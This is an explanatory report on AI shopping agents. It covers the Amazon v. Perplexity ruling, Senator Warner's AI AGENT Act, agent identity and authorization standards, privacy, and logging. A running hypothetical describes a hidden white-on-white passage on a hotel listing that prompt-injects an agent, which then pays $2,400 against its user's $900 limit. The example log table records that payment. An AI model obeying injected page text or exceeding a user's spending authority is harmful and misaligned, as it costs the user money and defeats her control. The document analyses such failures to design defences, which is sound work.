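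The participants were volunteers from an AI company who used money they had been given to buy their colleagues' belongings. They were mostly happy with the result, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. Businesses trying to profit from strangers would have stronger reasons to exploit a weak agent. Anthropic warns that sellers may start optimizing for agents' attention and that prompt injection could become a problem in these markets.

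### Who can get a capable agent?

If better agents cost more, people with more money will get better prices. But one person may not save enough to justify the cost. At a saving of $2.45 per purchase, a buyer would have to make nine purchases a month to cover a $20 monthly subscription. A business that sells thousands of items can spread the cost of a strong agent over all of them. So businesses with expensive agents will probably deal with customers who have cheap ones, which would add to the advantages that large sellers already have.

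Agents could also make outcomes more equal. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* points out that agents can help people find the best deals and get past dark patterns, which are website designs that push visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Someone who never has time to compare forty hotels might gain more from a mediocre agent than a careful shopper gains from an excellent one. Project Deal didn't test this, because it compared a strong agent with a weak one and neither with a person bargaining alone.

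Paying for a good agent also doesn't help if shops refuse to deal with it. A large online shop may have good reasons to keep out software it doesn't trust, but it may also block outside agents so that customers use its own agent or keep looking at its advertisements.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading US case on whether a website may block a user's agent concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet runs on the user's computer and has an optional feature called the Assistant, which can shop on request. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for its next step.

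Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter Amazon's store, and it repeated this afterwards. Perplexity did not label the Assistant in its user-agent string, the line of text that identifies visiting software to a website. The label would have let Amazon block the Assistant. The two companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

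Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the federal law, Amazon had to show, among other things, that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without authorization. In March 2026 the district court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant out of customers' accounts until trial. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court thought Amazon would probably win because Amazon had not authorized the access and its customers' permission was not enough. An appeals court soon put the order on hold.

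On appeal, Amazon argued that the Assistant acts autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers, so its actions are Perplexity's. It relied on Facebook's earlier win against Power Ventures, which, with users' consent, kept causing messages to be sent through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Perplexity answered that its servers never contacted Amazon's, and that the information went to the customer's computer first and reached Perplexity only as screenshots. On this view, the Assistant is like Apple's Safari browser when it fills in a customer's address at checkout.

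In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026), writing for a Ninth Circuit panel, sided with Perplexity on August 4 and lifted the injunction. The federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, which means a person or company. The panel held that the customer accesses Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool. Perplexity did not access Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. The panel added that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access.

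Amazon had also argued that the Assistant might miss the best price or delivery option and so damage Amazon's reputation with customers. The panel found this evidence weak, partly because it was unclear how far customers would blame the Assistant they had chosen to use. It also found the security evidence weak. Only one of the risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon's.

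The ruling is narrow. The district court had decided that a customer's permission could not override Amazon's refusal. The Ninth Circuit didn't reach that question, because it found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers. It also didn't decide whether an agent must announce itself. Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, and whether more control over the Assistant would change the answer.

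Amazon also keeps the right to regulate access through its terms of service, so it could presumably forbid customers to shop with outside agents and close the accounts of those who do. Perplexity's victory would then be of little use to customers who need their accounts. For now, a developer whose agent shops on Amazon is probably not breaking these two hacking laws, but nobody has a right to make Amazon let the agent in.

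Amazon petitioned the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court turned down Amazon's latest bid on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon then filed a new complaint in the district court, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The accusation could matter a great deal because the panel limited its decision to the facts before it. Amazon had also blocked Muse, Meta's AI product, from its store by September 21.

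### Should a shop be able to refuse an agent?

Amazon's strongest argument is about security. A website can't inspect every agent that visits, and no model in Dziemian and colleagues' competition resisted every attack. A shop that can't refuse an unsafe agent may have to deal with the fraud and refund claims that follow.

Perplexity responded in its appeal that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" customers with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon did launch its own agents in 2025. The digital rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, calls the Ninth Circuit's reading correct both legally and technically, because users operate the tool.

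A shop that bans other companies' agents can have real security concerns and also gain from keeping competitors out, and a court applying a hacking law has no good way to separate the two. Requiring agents to identify themselves would help a shop screen out dangerous ones, but it would also make it easy to block every agent except the shop's own. Perplexity therefore had a commercial reason to leave out the label. A disclosure rule is fairer to users if it also limits what a platform may do with the information.

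### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a trade of this kind. His AI AGENT Act would require large platforms to admit outside agents, and would require the companies behind those agents to register and accept duties to their users. He introduced it as S. 5051 on July 21, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). Both chambers need to pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, or Warner will have to introduce it again.

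The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes four main parts of the bill: a right for users to delegate, access for agents on fair terms, duties toward users, and registration with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), a discussion draft from June, shows more fully how these parts would work, though some details may differ in the introduced bill.

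Under the draft, users could appoint an agent to shop, manage their accounts and handle their posts on a large platform, on the same terms that apply to the users themselves. A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Roomquay might be too small, in which case it could still turn Dana's agent away.

A large platform would have to provide an interface for agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. If it gave its own agent a better connection, it would have to offer competitors an equivalent one. It could charge for heavy use, but only in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk.

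The platform could refuse an agent whose provider hadn't registered, or one that repeatedly facilitated fraud. It could also set reasonable security standards and refuse agents that failed them. It would have to report each such refusal to the FTC and explain it to the provider, which would get time to fix the problem (14 days in the draft) and could appeal. So Amazon could still keep out an unsafe agent, but it would have to give reasons that others could check.

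An agent's duties would resemble those of a human fiduciary. It would have to follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, avoid foreseeable harm to the user and act with ordinary care. It couldn't benefit itself at the user's expense or use the user's data for advertising. It would have to keep real-time records and show them to the user on request. It could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission. No contract or terms of service could waive these duties.

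Providers would have to register before their agents used the new interfaces, and the FTC could remove those that broke the rules. Independent bodies could certify agents, and certified agents would be presumed to comply. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. The draft also treats people who run an agent for themselves as providers, so a hobbyist with a homemade shopping agent would apparently have to register.

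The bill would not fully settle the dispute over Comet. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user, as the Assistant does. The bill is written for agents that connect through a separate channel, where the platform can recognize them and cut them off if necessary. How agents would prove their identity there is largely a matter for technical standards.

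Letting agents in would also do nothing about unequal bargaining. The duty of care might stop a provider from offering a very bad agent, but an agent could meet it and still pay $2.45 more than the best one. The ban on using data for advertising could widen the gap. Davis Wright Tremaine expects it to push providers toward subscriptions and flat fees, which removes a conflict of interest but makes a loyal agent harder to afford.

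The bill also doesn't specify when an agent's purchase legally binds the user, or how the customer, the seller, the platform and the agent's provider should divide the loss when an agent acts without authority. Davis Wright Tremaine gives an example of such a loss that is almost identical to Dana's booking.

Under the June draft, the $2,400 payment would go against Dana's directions, and Tessel would have to show that it had taken reasonable measures to prevent such actions. Dana could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives her no right to sue under the Act, and it attributes an agent's violations to the provider only when they form a pattern. The draft also sets up a group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing harm to businesses and the government when agents act because of fraud, misuse or genuine mistake, but the group's task does not mention consumers.

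## How can others tell that an agent is acting, and for whom?

A website that admits some agents and refuses others has to tell them apart, and at present it often can't. If Dana gives Tessel's agent her Roomquay password and the agent books a room, Roomquay's records will show that Dana logged in and booked it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that people now commonly give agents their passwords and keys. It warns that this leaves gaps in accountability, particularly in finance and health care, where records have to show who did what.

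Roomquay might want to know whether a visitor is an AI, which agent it is, who authorized it and what it may do. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A staff badge, for example, identifies an employee but doesn't show that the employee may sign contracts. Different people also need different answers. A site that accepts reviews only from human guests just needs to know whether an AI is writing. A bank deciding whether to approve a payment needs to know what the customer allowed, and may not care whether software or a person entered the card number. Forkast's *What is agent identity* (2026) adds two questions that matter to companies running agents: whether they can cut off a misbehaving agent immediately, and whether anyone has tampered with an agent since they approved it.

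Identifying an agent can mean identifying a product, a version of that product or a single running copy. Tessel might have 5,000 copies of its agent working at once, each for a different customer, with only one having read the Quillon's hidden passage. To stop that copy without interrupting the other 4,999 customers, Tessel needs an identifier for the copy as well as for the product.

### What an identifier could contain

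The idea of agent identifiers comes largely from two 2024 papers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024), which Kolt coauthored, compares identifiers with watermarks, the hidden marks that some companies put in AI-generated text, images or audio. An identifier could accompany any request that an agent sends to another service, including a hotel booking, which has no text or image to watermark.

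Chan and colleagues want this information about agents in use because testing before release can't provide it. Two agents built on the same model may have different tools and instructions, so Roomquay would learn little about what Tessel's agent can do from a safety report on Norvane's model.

Later in 2024 Alan Chan, Kolt and other researchers developed the proposal in *IDs for AI Systems*. They would give each instance of a system, such as one chat session, an ID that the people and services dealing with it could use to look up information about it. For Tessel's agent, the ID might lead to the name of the deployer, the model and its version, a contact for complaints, any safety certificates and a history of incidents. This information wouldn't have to include Dana's name. The researchers thought IDs were most justified for AI systems that could have a large effect on the world, for example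 by making payments or contacting people.

They also expected some demand for IDs even if no law required them. Roomquay could offer identified agents faster service, for example, which would give Tessel a reason to label its own. But an identifier is only worth checking if it is hard to forge, and a fraudster could copy Tessel's label if it were only text. The user-agent string that Amazon and Perplexity argued about has the same weakness, since any program can send any string.

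### Proving identity and granting permission

Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request, from authorization, which determines what that person or program may do. Spruce Systems (2026), a company that sells identity software, recommends that authentication for agents use cryptography and borrow from the levels of assurance NIST defines for people.

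The usual cryptographic tool is a digital signature. Tessel creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. It uses the private key to sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches. If someone changes a single character of the message, the check fails. A fraudster can copy Tessel's name and public key but can't produce new signatures without the private key.

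For authorization, many websites and apps already use a standard called OAuth. It lets Dana give Tessel limited access to her Roomquay account without revealing her password:

1. Tessel sends Dana to Roomquay's own login page.
2. Dana logs in there and sees what Tessel is asking for, such as permission to search and make bookings.
3. If she agrees, Roomquay issues Tessel an access token, a short piece of data that stands for that permission.
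4. The agent sends the token with each request, and Roomquay checks that it covers the request and has not expired.

The token's scope is the list of permitted actions. Roomquay can end the agent's access by cancelling the token or letting it expire, and Dana keeps her password. A companion standard, OpenID Connect, adds an identity token with information about the person who logged in. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) notes that OAuth is also the main way to authorize agents in the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools and data.

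OAuth scopes are often too broad for an agent that spends money. A scope called "make bookings" covers both a room at $90 and a suite at $9,000. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program ask for something more specific, such as one payment of at most $900 to a hotel. NIST lists it among the newer standards that could give agents narrower permissions. Roomquay would have to support the extension, though, and write software that checks each booking against the limit.

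### Recording the user and the agent separately

A token that names only Dana has much the same problem as a shared password, because the record still shows her doing everything. Another extension of OAuth, token exchange, can fix this. Tessel's agent presents Dana's token and proof of its own identity, and receives a new token. The new token has one field for the person whose authority the agent is using (Dana) and another for the party acting (the agent). Engineers call this delegation, as opposed to impersonation, where the token names only the user.

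If the agent passes the work to another agent, a second exchange can put the new agent in the acting field and move the first one down a level. In principle, Roomquay could then read the whole chain from the checkout program back to Dana. But under the standard, the earlier actors are listed for information only. A service decides whether to allow a request based on Dana and the current agent, so an unsafe agent in the middle of the chain would not by itself cause a refusal.

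NHI Management Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* regards these longer chains as the hard problem. OAuth can handle one agent acting for one user, but when agent A delegates to agent B and B calls on C, the record of who is responsible and what each may do can fragment. No agent should pass on more permission than it received. If Dana allows $900, the first agent may pass on $700 but not $1,200. NIST points to work on transaction tokens, which would carry the limits of the original permission along the chain so that each delegation can narrow them.

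Neither technique helps if an agent gives its own token to a subagent. Roomquay would receive a valid token with the first agent's name on it and have no sign that another program was using it. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers lacked methods for determining when an agent had created a subagent.

Token exchange also assumes that the agent can prove which program it is. Companies already have this problem with ordinary software, since a large business may run thousands of programs that have to verify one another's identity. SPIFFE, short for Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, gives each running program, or workload, a name and a signed document to prove it. Before issuing the document, a related system called SPIRE checks, for instance, which machine the program is on and which software package it came from. The documents typically expire quickly and SPIRE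 replaces them automatically, so nobody has to store a permanent key in a file.

This shows that a program is the one Tessel installed, but not that it will behave as it did yesterday. If Tessel's agent sends its questions to a model on Norvane's computers, Norvane could update that model overnight without changing the agent's SPIFFE identity. The agent would also keep its identity after a prompt injection, which changes what the agent does without altering its software.

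*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) combines these parts into one design with three tokens. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and a delegation token links the two. The user issues the delegation token, which states what the agent may do and under what conditions the token remains valid. A service can check all three before it accepts a request.

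South and colleagues also considered how people would set the limits. Dana would rather type "a good hotel, $900 at most" than fill in a form for every permission. But a language model that reinterprets her sentence at each step could accept a stranger's claim that she has changed her mind. They therefore propose translating the sentence into fixed, machine-readable rules that people can inspect and ordinary software can enforce. The $900 limit is easy to write as a rule, but the model would still have to judge whether a hotel is "good".

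### Signed web requests and payment mandates

OAuth works when the user has an account and the website has agreed to issue tokens. Much of what agents do is simpler, such as opening a public page to compare prices. In 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, proposed a method for such tasks called Web Bot Auth. A group at the Internet Engineering Task Force is now developing it.

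The company behind an agent publishes its public key on its own website. The agent attaches a signature to each request, and the site it is visiting fetches the key to check the signature. The signature covers the site's address and a short period of validity, so someone who copies it can't use it on a different site or after it expires. OpenAI was early to use the method, for its ChatGPT agent.

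Roomquay can use a signature of this kind to verify that Tessel sent the request, but the signature doesn't identify Dana or show that she agreed to anything. Roomquay also has to decide whether to trust Tessel, since a criminal can publish a key and sign requests too. Many sites rely on a traffic-filtering company to keep a list of acceptable signers. This is convenient, but it gives that company considerable power over which agents can use the web, and a small developer may struggle to get on the list.

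Payments need evidence of what the customer wanted. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, in which a customer signs a mandate, a digital statement of what an agent may buy. If Dana is present at checkout, she can sign a mandate for the exact room and price. Otherwise, she can sign one in advance that sets conditions, such as the kind of purchase and the most she will pay. Another mandate shows the payment network that an agent took part.

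Because Dana signed the mandate, she can use it to show that she set a limit, and the hotel can use it to show that she agreed to a purchase within that limit. This works only if the agent has no access to Dana's key, since it could otherwise sign a new mandate for her and raise its own limit.

### Dana's booking as a chain of credentials

Suppose Tessel and Roomquay had adopted all these methods, and Tessel divided the work between two agents. A search agent finds the room, then hands over to a checkout agent that completes the booking. By the time the checkout agent asks for payment, six credentials are in use.

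| Credential | Who issues or signs it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Identity token | Tessel's login service | The user is Dana, who logged in at 10:00 |
| Workload identity | Tessel | This program is checkout agent, copy 4417; valid until 11:00 |
| Search agent's access token | Roomquay | User: Dana. Acting: search agent. May search and hold rooms until 11:00 |
| Checkout agent's access token | Roomquay | User: Dana. Acting: checkout agent, after search agent. May complete one booking by 10:20 |
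| Request signature | Tessel | This request to Roomquay comes from Tessel; valid for one minute |
| Payment mandate | Dana | One New York hotel stay, three nights, at most $900 in total; valid today |

The search agent reads the hidden passage and picks the best room at the non-refundable rate. The checkout agent then asks to pay $2,400. Dana is the user, copy 4417 is a genuine copy of Tessel's program, the access tokens have not expired, and the signature matches. Five of the six credentials are valid, so a system that checked only those five would allow the booking.

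The mandate stops the $2,400 charge because Dana's card issuer, or whichever payment company does the checking, compares it with the $900 limit and declines it. The check is ordinary code and doesn't involve a language model, so the hidden passage can't influence it. The agent can't change the limit without invalidating Dana's signature. This puts the safeguard recommended earlier, a payment program that rejects charges above $900, outside Tessel's control, so Dana would no longer depend on Tessel to install it.

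The $900 limit has to apply to the whole purchase. If the payment company checked each charge separately, an agent could pay $2,400 in three charges of $800, and each would pass. With a running total, the first charge leaves $100, so the second fails. The company also needs to know whether the limit includes taxes and any fee the hotel collects on arrival.

The amount in the mandate must also be correct. If Tessel's agent fills in the mandate and writes $9,000 by mistake, Dana's signature will authorize that amount unless she notices the error. She should see the amount on a screen that the agent doesn't control, such as her bank's app.

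Dana could get much of this protection much more simply with a virtual card, a temporary card number with a spending limit that some banks and card companies offer. A $900 limit would have blocked the payment even if Roomquay didn't know an agent was involved. For a single purchase by one customer, the limit matters more than the identity. The identifiers become important when Roomquay wants to know which deployer keeps sending it agents that attempt impossible payments, or when the payment goes through and somebody has to work out why.

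### NIST's identity project

No standard yet specifies how to put these parts together. Some are well established (OAuth 2.0 dates from 2012 and token exchange from 2020), but Forkast reported that as of mid-2026 nobody had ratified a single standard for agent identity. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, described a mismatch between the detailed results that people and agents expect from identity systems and what organisations have built. In August 2026 the US intelligence official Doug Cossa acknowledged that federal agencies also had no unified system for establishing the identity of AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

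NIST is trying to bring the standards together. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence builds working examples from commercial products and publishes guides that other organisations can follow. The center's concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, came out in February 2026 and was open for comment until April 2. Its long list of questions for reviewers includes several difficult ones, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, and how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do.

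Another question concerns information that becomes sensitive when an agent combines it. An employee may have permission to see each of three files, but not the conclusion an agent draws from all three. Checking each file separately would miss this. Booth and colleagues also ask what would limit the damage after a prompt injection succeeds, a sensible question because no model has proved immune.

The concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session scheduled for November 10. The session was to cover what NIST had learned from the responses and how they had shaped a planned project to demonstrate how to identify, authenticate and authorize agents.

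In its August post, which drew on the comments, NIST argues that companies are repeating old mistakes in their hurry to deploy agents. Besides shared passwords, it criticizes permanent keys, overly broad access and running an agent under an employee's own account. An agent run that way can do everything the employee can, and the company can't tell from its records which of them acted.

The post is also skeptical about asking people to approve each action. Attackers who have stolen a password sometimes send the owner repeated login requests until the owner taps "approve" to make them stop. NIST expects that if agents ask too often, users will similarly click "allow" just to keep the work moving. Those approvals would be weak evidence of consent. One remedy under development is to have the user approve a plan for the whole task in advance, much as Dana's mandate covers one whole trip.

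A second post on October 27, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), moved from common mistakes to principles for designing such systems. The center has also promised an online resource hub and further publications. NIST's guides don't bind private companies, although large buyers often ask their suppliers to follow them.

The project does not yet cover Dana's booking, because Booth and colleagues limited the first phase to agents that businesses run internally, such as office assistants, security tools and programs that write software. A company can register its own agents, inspect them and switch them off. Roomquay has no such control over an agent that arrives from Tessel, and NIST acknowledges that consumer services may struggle even to tell an agent from a human when the user has shared a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops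 alternatives to passwords, is in the early stages of developing credentials that would link an agent to its user. Businesses will therefore probably have good guidance for their internal agents well before shops have any for their customers' agents.

### Extending old standards or building new ones

NIST wants to build on existing standards. Kalyanasundaram (2026) supports this approach in a workshop paper, arguing that agents should have their own identities, managed from creation to removal through extensions to the standards companies already use. If each AI company invented its own identity system, Roomquay would have to connect to every one of them, and each would have its own weaknesses.

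Critics of this approach point out that the older standards were designed for programs that do much the same thing every day. Login systems tend to check a program at the start and then trust it, but an agent may change tools, read a hostile web page and start a subagent within a few minutes. Some researchers have proposed new systems for agents, with a directory for finding them and a way to withdraw an agent's permission everywhere at once.

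The current arrangement doesn't reliably let people withdraw an agent's permission to act. If Dana cancels her trip at 10:05, Tessel can stop its own agents, but a token that another company has already accepted may keep working until it expires. Shorter token lifetimes reduce the damage but don't eliminate it. Even so, a spending limit that existing payment systems could enforce would have been enough in Dana's case, without a new kind of identity. That is one reason to extend the old standards first.

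### What a valid credential leaves open

Dana could still get a booking she didn't want even if everything in the table were valid. If the hidden passage had told the agent to book a non-refundable, windowless room at $890, the mandate would have allowed it. The hotel could then use the credentials against her by producing a signed statement that she had agreed to spend up to $900 on a New York hotel. She could add conditions to the mandate, such as a refundable rate, but she can only exclude problems she thinks of beforehand.

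*Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) reports that agents are exposing gaps between identity and authority, and that companies and industry groups are responding with ways for people to approve what agents do. The gap between authority and intention is harder to close, because a signed mandate can record what Dana permitted but not what she would have chosen after seeing the room.

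Identifiers also depend on deployers' willingness to sign their agents' requests. A dishonest deployer can instead send unsigned requests that look like they come from a person using a web browser. Roomquay can be confident that a visitor with Tessel's signature comes from Tessel, but it can't conclude that a visitor without a signature is human. Labels therefore work best for identifying agents that someone is willing to vouch for, and do little to expose other agents.

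Refusing all unsigned visitors would also turn away human customers. Sites could instead ask for credentials only at points where people already expect some checking, such as when they pay or create an account. Warner's AI AGENT Act would require registration to use large platforms' agent interfaces, which would give honest providers a reason to identify themselves but wouldn't make concealment any harder.

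### Stolen keys

Thieves can also steal a real agent's credentials. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use. The same is true of API keys, the long passwords that programs use to reach other services. These keys often have no expiry date and give access to everything the service offers. NIST notes that people leave them unprotected in settings files, notes and logs. An agent that reads many files may come across one, and an agent that carries keys from tool to tool gives thieves more places to find them.

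A method called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession makes a stolen token less useful. The agent has a private key, and the token contains a fingerprint of the matching public key. The agent must also produce a fresh signature with each request, so someone who copied the token from a log but lacks the private key can't use it. Short lifetimes also help. If the checkout agent's token expires at 10:20, a thief can't use it that afternoon.

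Neither measure protects against an attacker who takes control of the agent itself. An agent following instructions in a hidden passage still has its private key and will sign the attacker's request just as it would sign Dana's. Prompt injection can therefore let an attacker use a credential without stealing it, so narrow permissions matter even when the keys are safe.

### The cost to privacy

If every agent had a permanent identifier tied to a named person, websites could track that person across the internet more reliably than they do now. Dana's agent might book a hotel, compare clinics for a medical test and look up a lawyer who handles disputes with employers. If the three companies whose sites it used shared their records, they could link all of this to her. Without an agent, she could at least browse without logging in.

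Chan and colleagues acknowledge that visibility measures raise concerns about privacy and the concentration of power, and they call for more research on reducing the harm before anyone adopts them. The least intrusive option is to identify the company but not the customer. Roomquay usually needs somebody to contact when an agent misbehaves, and Tessel can fill that role. Tessel would know which customer the agent was working for and could name that customer if a court ordered it to. A public registry could likewise list responsible companies without naming users.

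When a site does need a fact about the user, selective disclosure lets the user reveal only that fact. Suppose the Quillon admits only guests over 21, and Dana has a digital identity document from her state. The state combines each fact about her with a random string, turns each combination into a fingerprint and signs the list of fingerprints. Her agent shows the hotel the signed list, the fact "over 21" and its random string. The hotel recomputes that fingerprint and finds it on the list. It doesn't learn her address or date of birth, because the random strings keep it from working out the facts behind the other fingerprints.

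However, if Dana's agent shows the same signed list to two hotels, they can recognize it and tell that the same person visited both. She can avoid this by getting a batch of lists and using each only once, or by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

### Proving that a real person is behind an agent

In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed personhood credentials, which would let people prove to websites that they are real people without revealing who they are. An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that an applicant is a person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. The holder can then use the credential on many websites, with a different pseudonym on each. The design is meant to prevent websites from linking the pseudonyms, even if the websites work with the issuer.

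Personhood credentials let people show that they are human, so a site no longer has to guess whether a visitor without an agent label is a person or a dishonest agent. Adler and colleagues also suggest that a person could use a credential to vouch for an AI agent. Roomquay could then limit each pseudonym to three rooms. Someone with 1,000 agents and one credential would still get only three, and Roomquay wouldn't need to know who that person was.

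People could sell or lend their credentials, so a site can't be sure that the person whose credential an agent uses knows what the agent is doing. A buyer with enough money could collect hundreds. Limits on each pseudonym make this more expensive, and an issuer can require holders to renew in person. Issuers would also gain power, since anyone they refuse could lose access to many services. People without documents or a suitable phone would be the most likely to miss out. Adler and colleagues favor having several issuers to reduce that dependence, although one person could then get a credential from each.

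The better these methods protect privacy, the less they help someone who has suffered a loss. A personhood credential could show the Quillon that a human authorized a booking, but the hotel couldn't use it to bill that person. For agents from companies like Tessel, naming the deployer mostly solves this problem, if the company still exists and has kept its records. It works less well when someone downloads a free model and runs an agent at home, because that person is both deployer and user, and an identifier that names the deployer also names the user.

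## What should be recorded about an agent's actions, and who may see the records?

Credentials can show which agent made a payment and on whose authority, but not what the agent read before it paid. To find that out, someone has to watch the agent while it works or keep a record to examine afterwards. Kolt notes that AI agents have an advantage over human ones here, because developers can design them to record their activities automatically and in detail. A human travel agent, for example, might not remember which hotels she compared.

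### Live monitoring and logging

Live monitoring checks an agent's actions as they happen, so that the deployer can stop a harmful one. Logging stores information about the actions for later. A company can do either without the other. Chan and colleagues compare monitoring to a messaging app's filter, which may delete a harmful message immediately without keeping a copy, and logging to a chat log, which keeps every message but doesn't block any.

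The difference matters to businesses that don't want an AI company to store their secrets. By 2024, some cloud companies offered these customers language models with "no logging", as long as the cloud company could monitor for abuse. Google's version, however, kept logs for 72 hours.

A live monitor has to decide immediately, so it works best with clear rules, such as a spending limit, a banned tool or a cap on the number of requests. At Tessel, a monitor could have held any payment above $900 until Dana confirmed it, much as a bank suspends a card when it suspects fraud. A monitor can also compare agents. Chan and colleagues suggest watching for prices that move together, a possible sign of collusion that nobody could detect from one hotel's agent alone.

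Other harms become visible only much later. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that recruits staff for a company over several years, from screening applications to judging how well the new employees perform. Any bias might become apparent only after someone compares hundreds of its decisions, perhaps with those of agents at other companies. Logs may therefore have to outlast the agent. If the company replaces it with a new agent that takes over its memory, investigators may need to combine the logs of both. An investigator who finds a new kind of failure in old logs can also write a rule so that live monitoring catches it next time.

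### How much to record, and for whom

A more detailed log is more useful to an investigator but reveals more about the agent's user. Tessel could keep only daily totals of bookings and complaints, but these wouldn't help Dana. A record of every message, page and payment would help her, but it would also contain her travel dates and anything personal she had mentioned. Chan and colleagues would collect more detail about agents that do riskier work, and suggest that agents trading in financial markets might need monitoring at least as strict as human traders get.

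A company can also store a detailed log and let most people see only part of it. Chan and colleagues would limit how many records each person can see, and in how much detail, to the minimum needed for a legitimate purpose. A regulator who wants to know how often bookings fail needs only totals. A researcher could study individual bookings with the names removed. Someone investigating Dana's payment needs only her records, and might have to show a compelling reason or get approval from an independent adjudicator to see them.

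Governments could learn a good deal from aggregate figures. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) lists some they could request, including how many people use a system, in which industries, for what purposes and with how much access to tools. Such figures could show that many employers rely on the same system to screen job applicants, without identifying any applicant.

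Recording agents' actions is easiest when a large company hosts the agents, because every input and output already passes through its computers. The company can search millions of users' records for patterns, although a leak would also expose millions of people. If someone downloads a model and runs an agent at home, no company sees the whole record. That is better for privacy, but the only full log is on the user's machine. A victim might want to sue that user, who can delete the log or never turn logging on. Stein and colleagues note that collecting usage data at scale from many small hosts would be difficult.

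Chan and colleagues suggest two ways to reach agents that people run themselves. Cloud companies could look for customers who run very large numbers of agents and ask them to prove that they keep logs, though this would miss a single agent on a laptop. Banks and websites could also refuse agents that lack such safeguards. Even if they accept every agent, they have their own records of each visit. Roomquay would have a record of a homemade agent's booking, and the bank would have a record of the payment, but neither would know what the owner had asked for.

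### Dana's booking in five log entries

A useful log entry records the time, the agent's identifier, the instruction it was following, the material it read, the tool it called, any human approval and the result, though few entries need all seven. The log below covers the original booking, with one agent and no spending cap. Every entry would also include the same identifier, for example "Tessel booking agent, copy 3082".

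| Entry | Time | Instruction, material or tool call | Approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:05 | Instruction from Dana: a good hotel in New York, three nights, at most $900 in total | Not applicable | Agent starts the task |
| 2 | 10:00:12 | Tool call: search Roomquay for New York hotels on Dana's dates, with no maximum price | Tessel requires none | 212 hotels |
| 3 | 10:00:31 | Tool call: open the Quillon's listing. Material read: full text of the page, including the white-on-white passage | Tessel requires none | Copy of the page goes into storage |
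| 4 | 10:00:58 | Tool call: pay the Quillon $2,400 with Dana's card, at the non-refundable rate | Tessel requires none | Card issuer accepts the payment |
| 5 | 10:01:03 | Message to Dana: the agent has found a well-reviewed hotel | Tessel requires none | Dana receives the message |

Entry 1 would stop Tessel from claiming that Dana had asked for the best room in the city. Entry 2 shows that the agent left out Dana's limit when it searched, a mistake unrelated to the hidden passage. Entry 3 is useful only because it includes the text of the page, which a web address alone would not preserve. The log should also identify the version of Norvane's model and include Tessel's standing instructions, since either could change before anyone investigates.

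Many companies already record what their software does in a common format, and one of the best known is OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard. It groups everything that programs do for one request into a trace, and divides the trace into spans. Each span covers one operation and records when it started and ended and which operation triggered it. Dana's booking would be one trace, and the payment would be a span within it. OpenTelemetry also has standard names for what AI agents do, such as calling a tool, so that logs from different companies are easier to compare.

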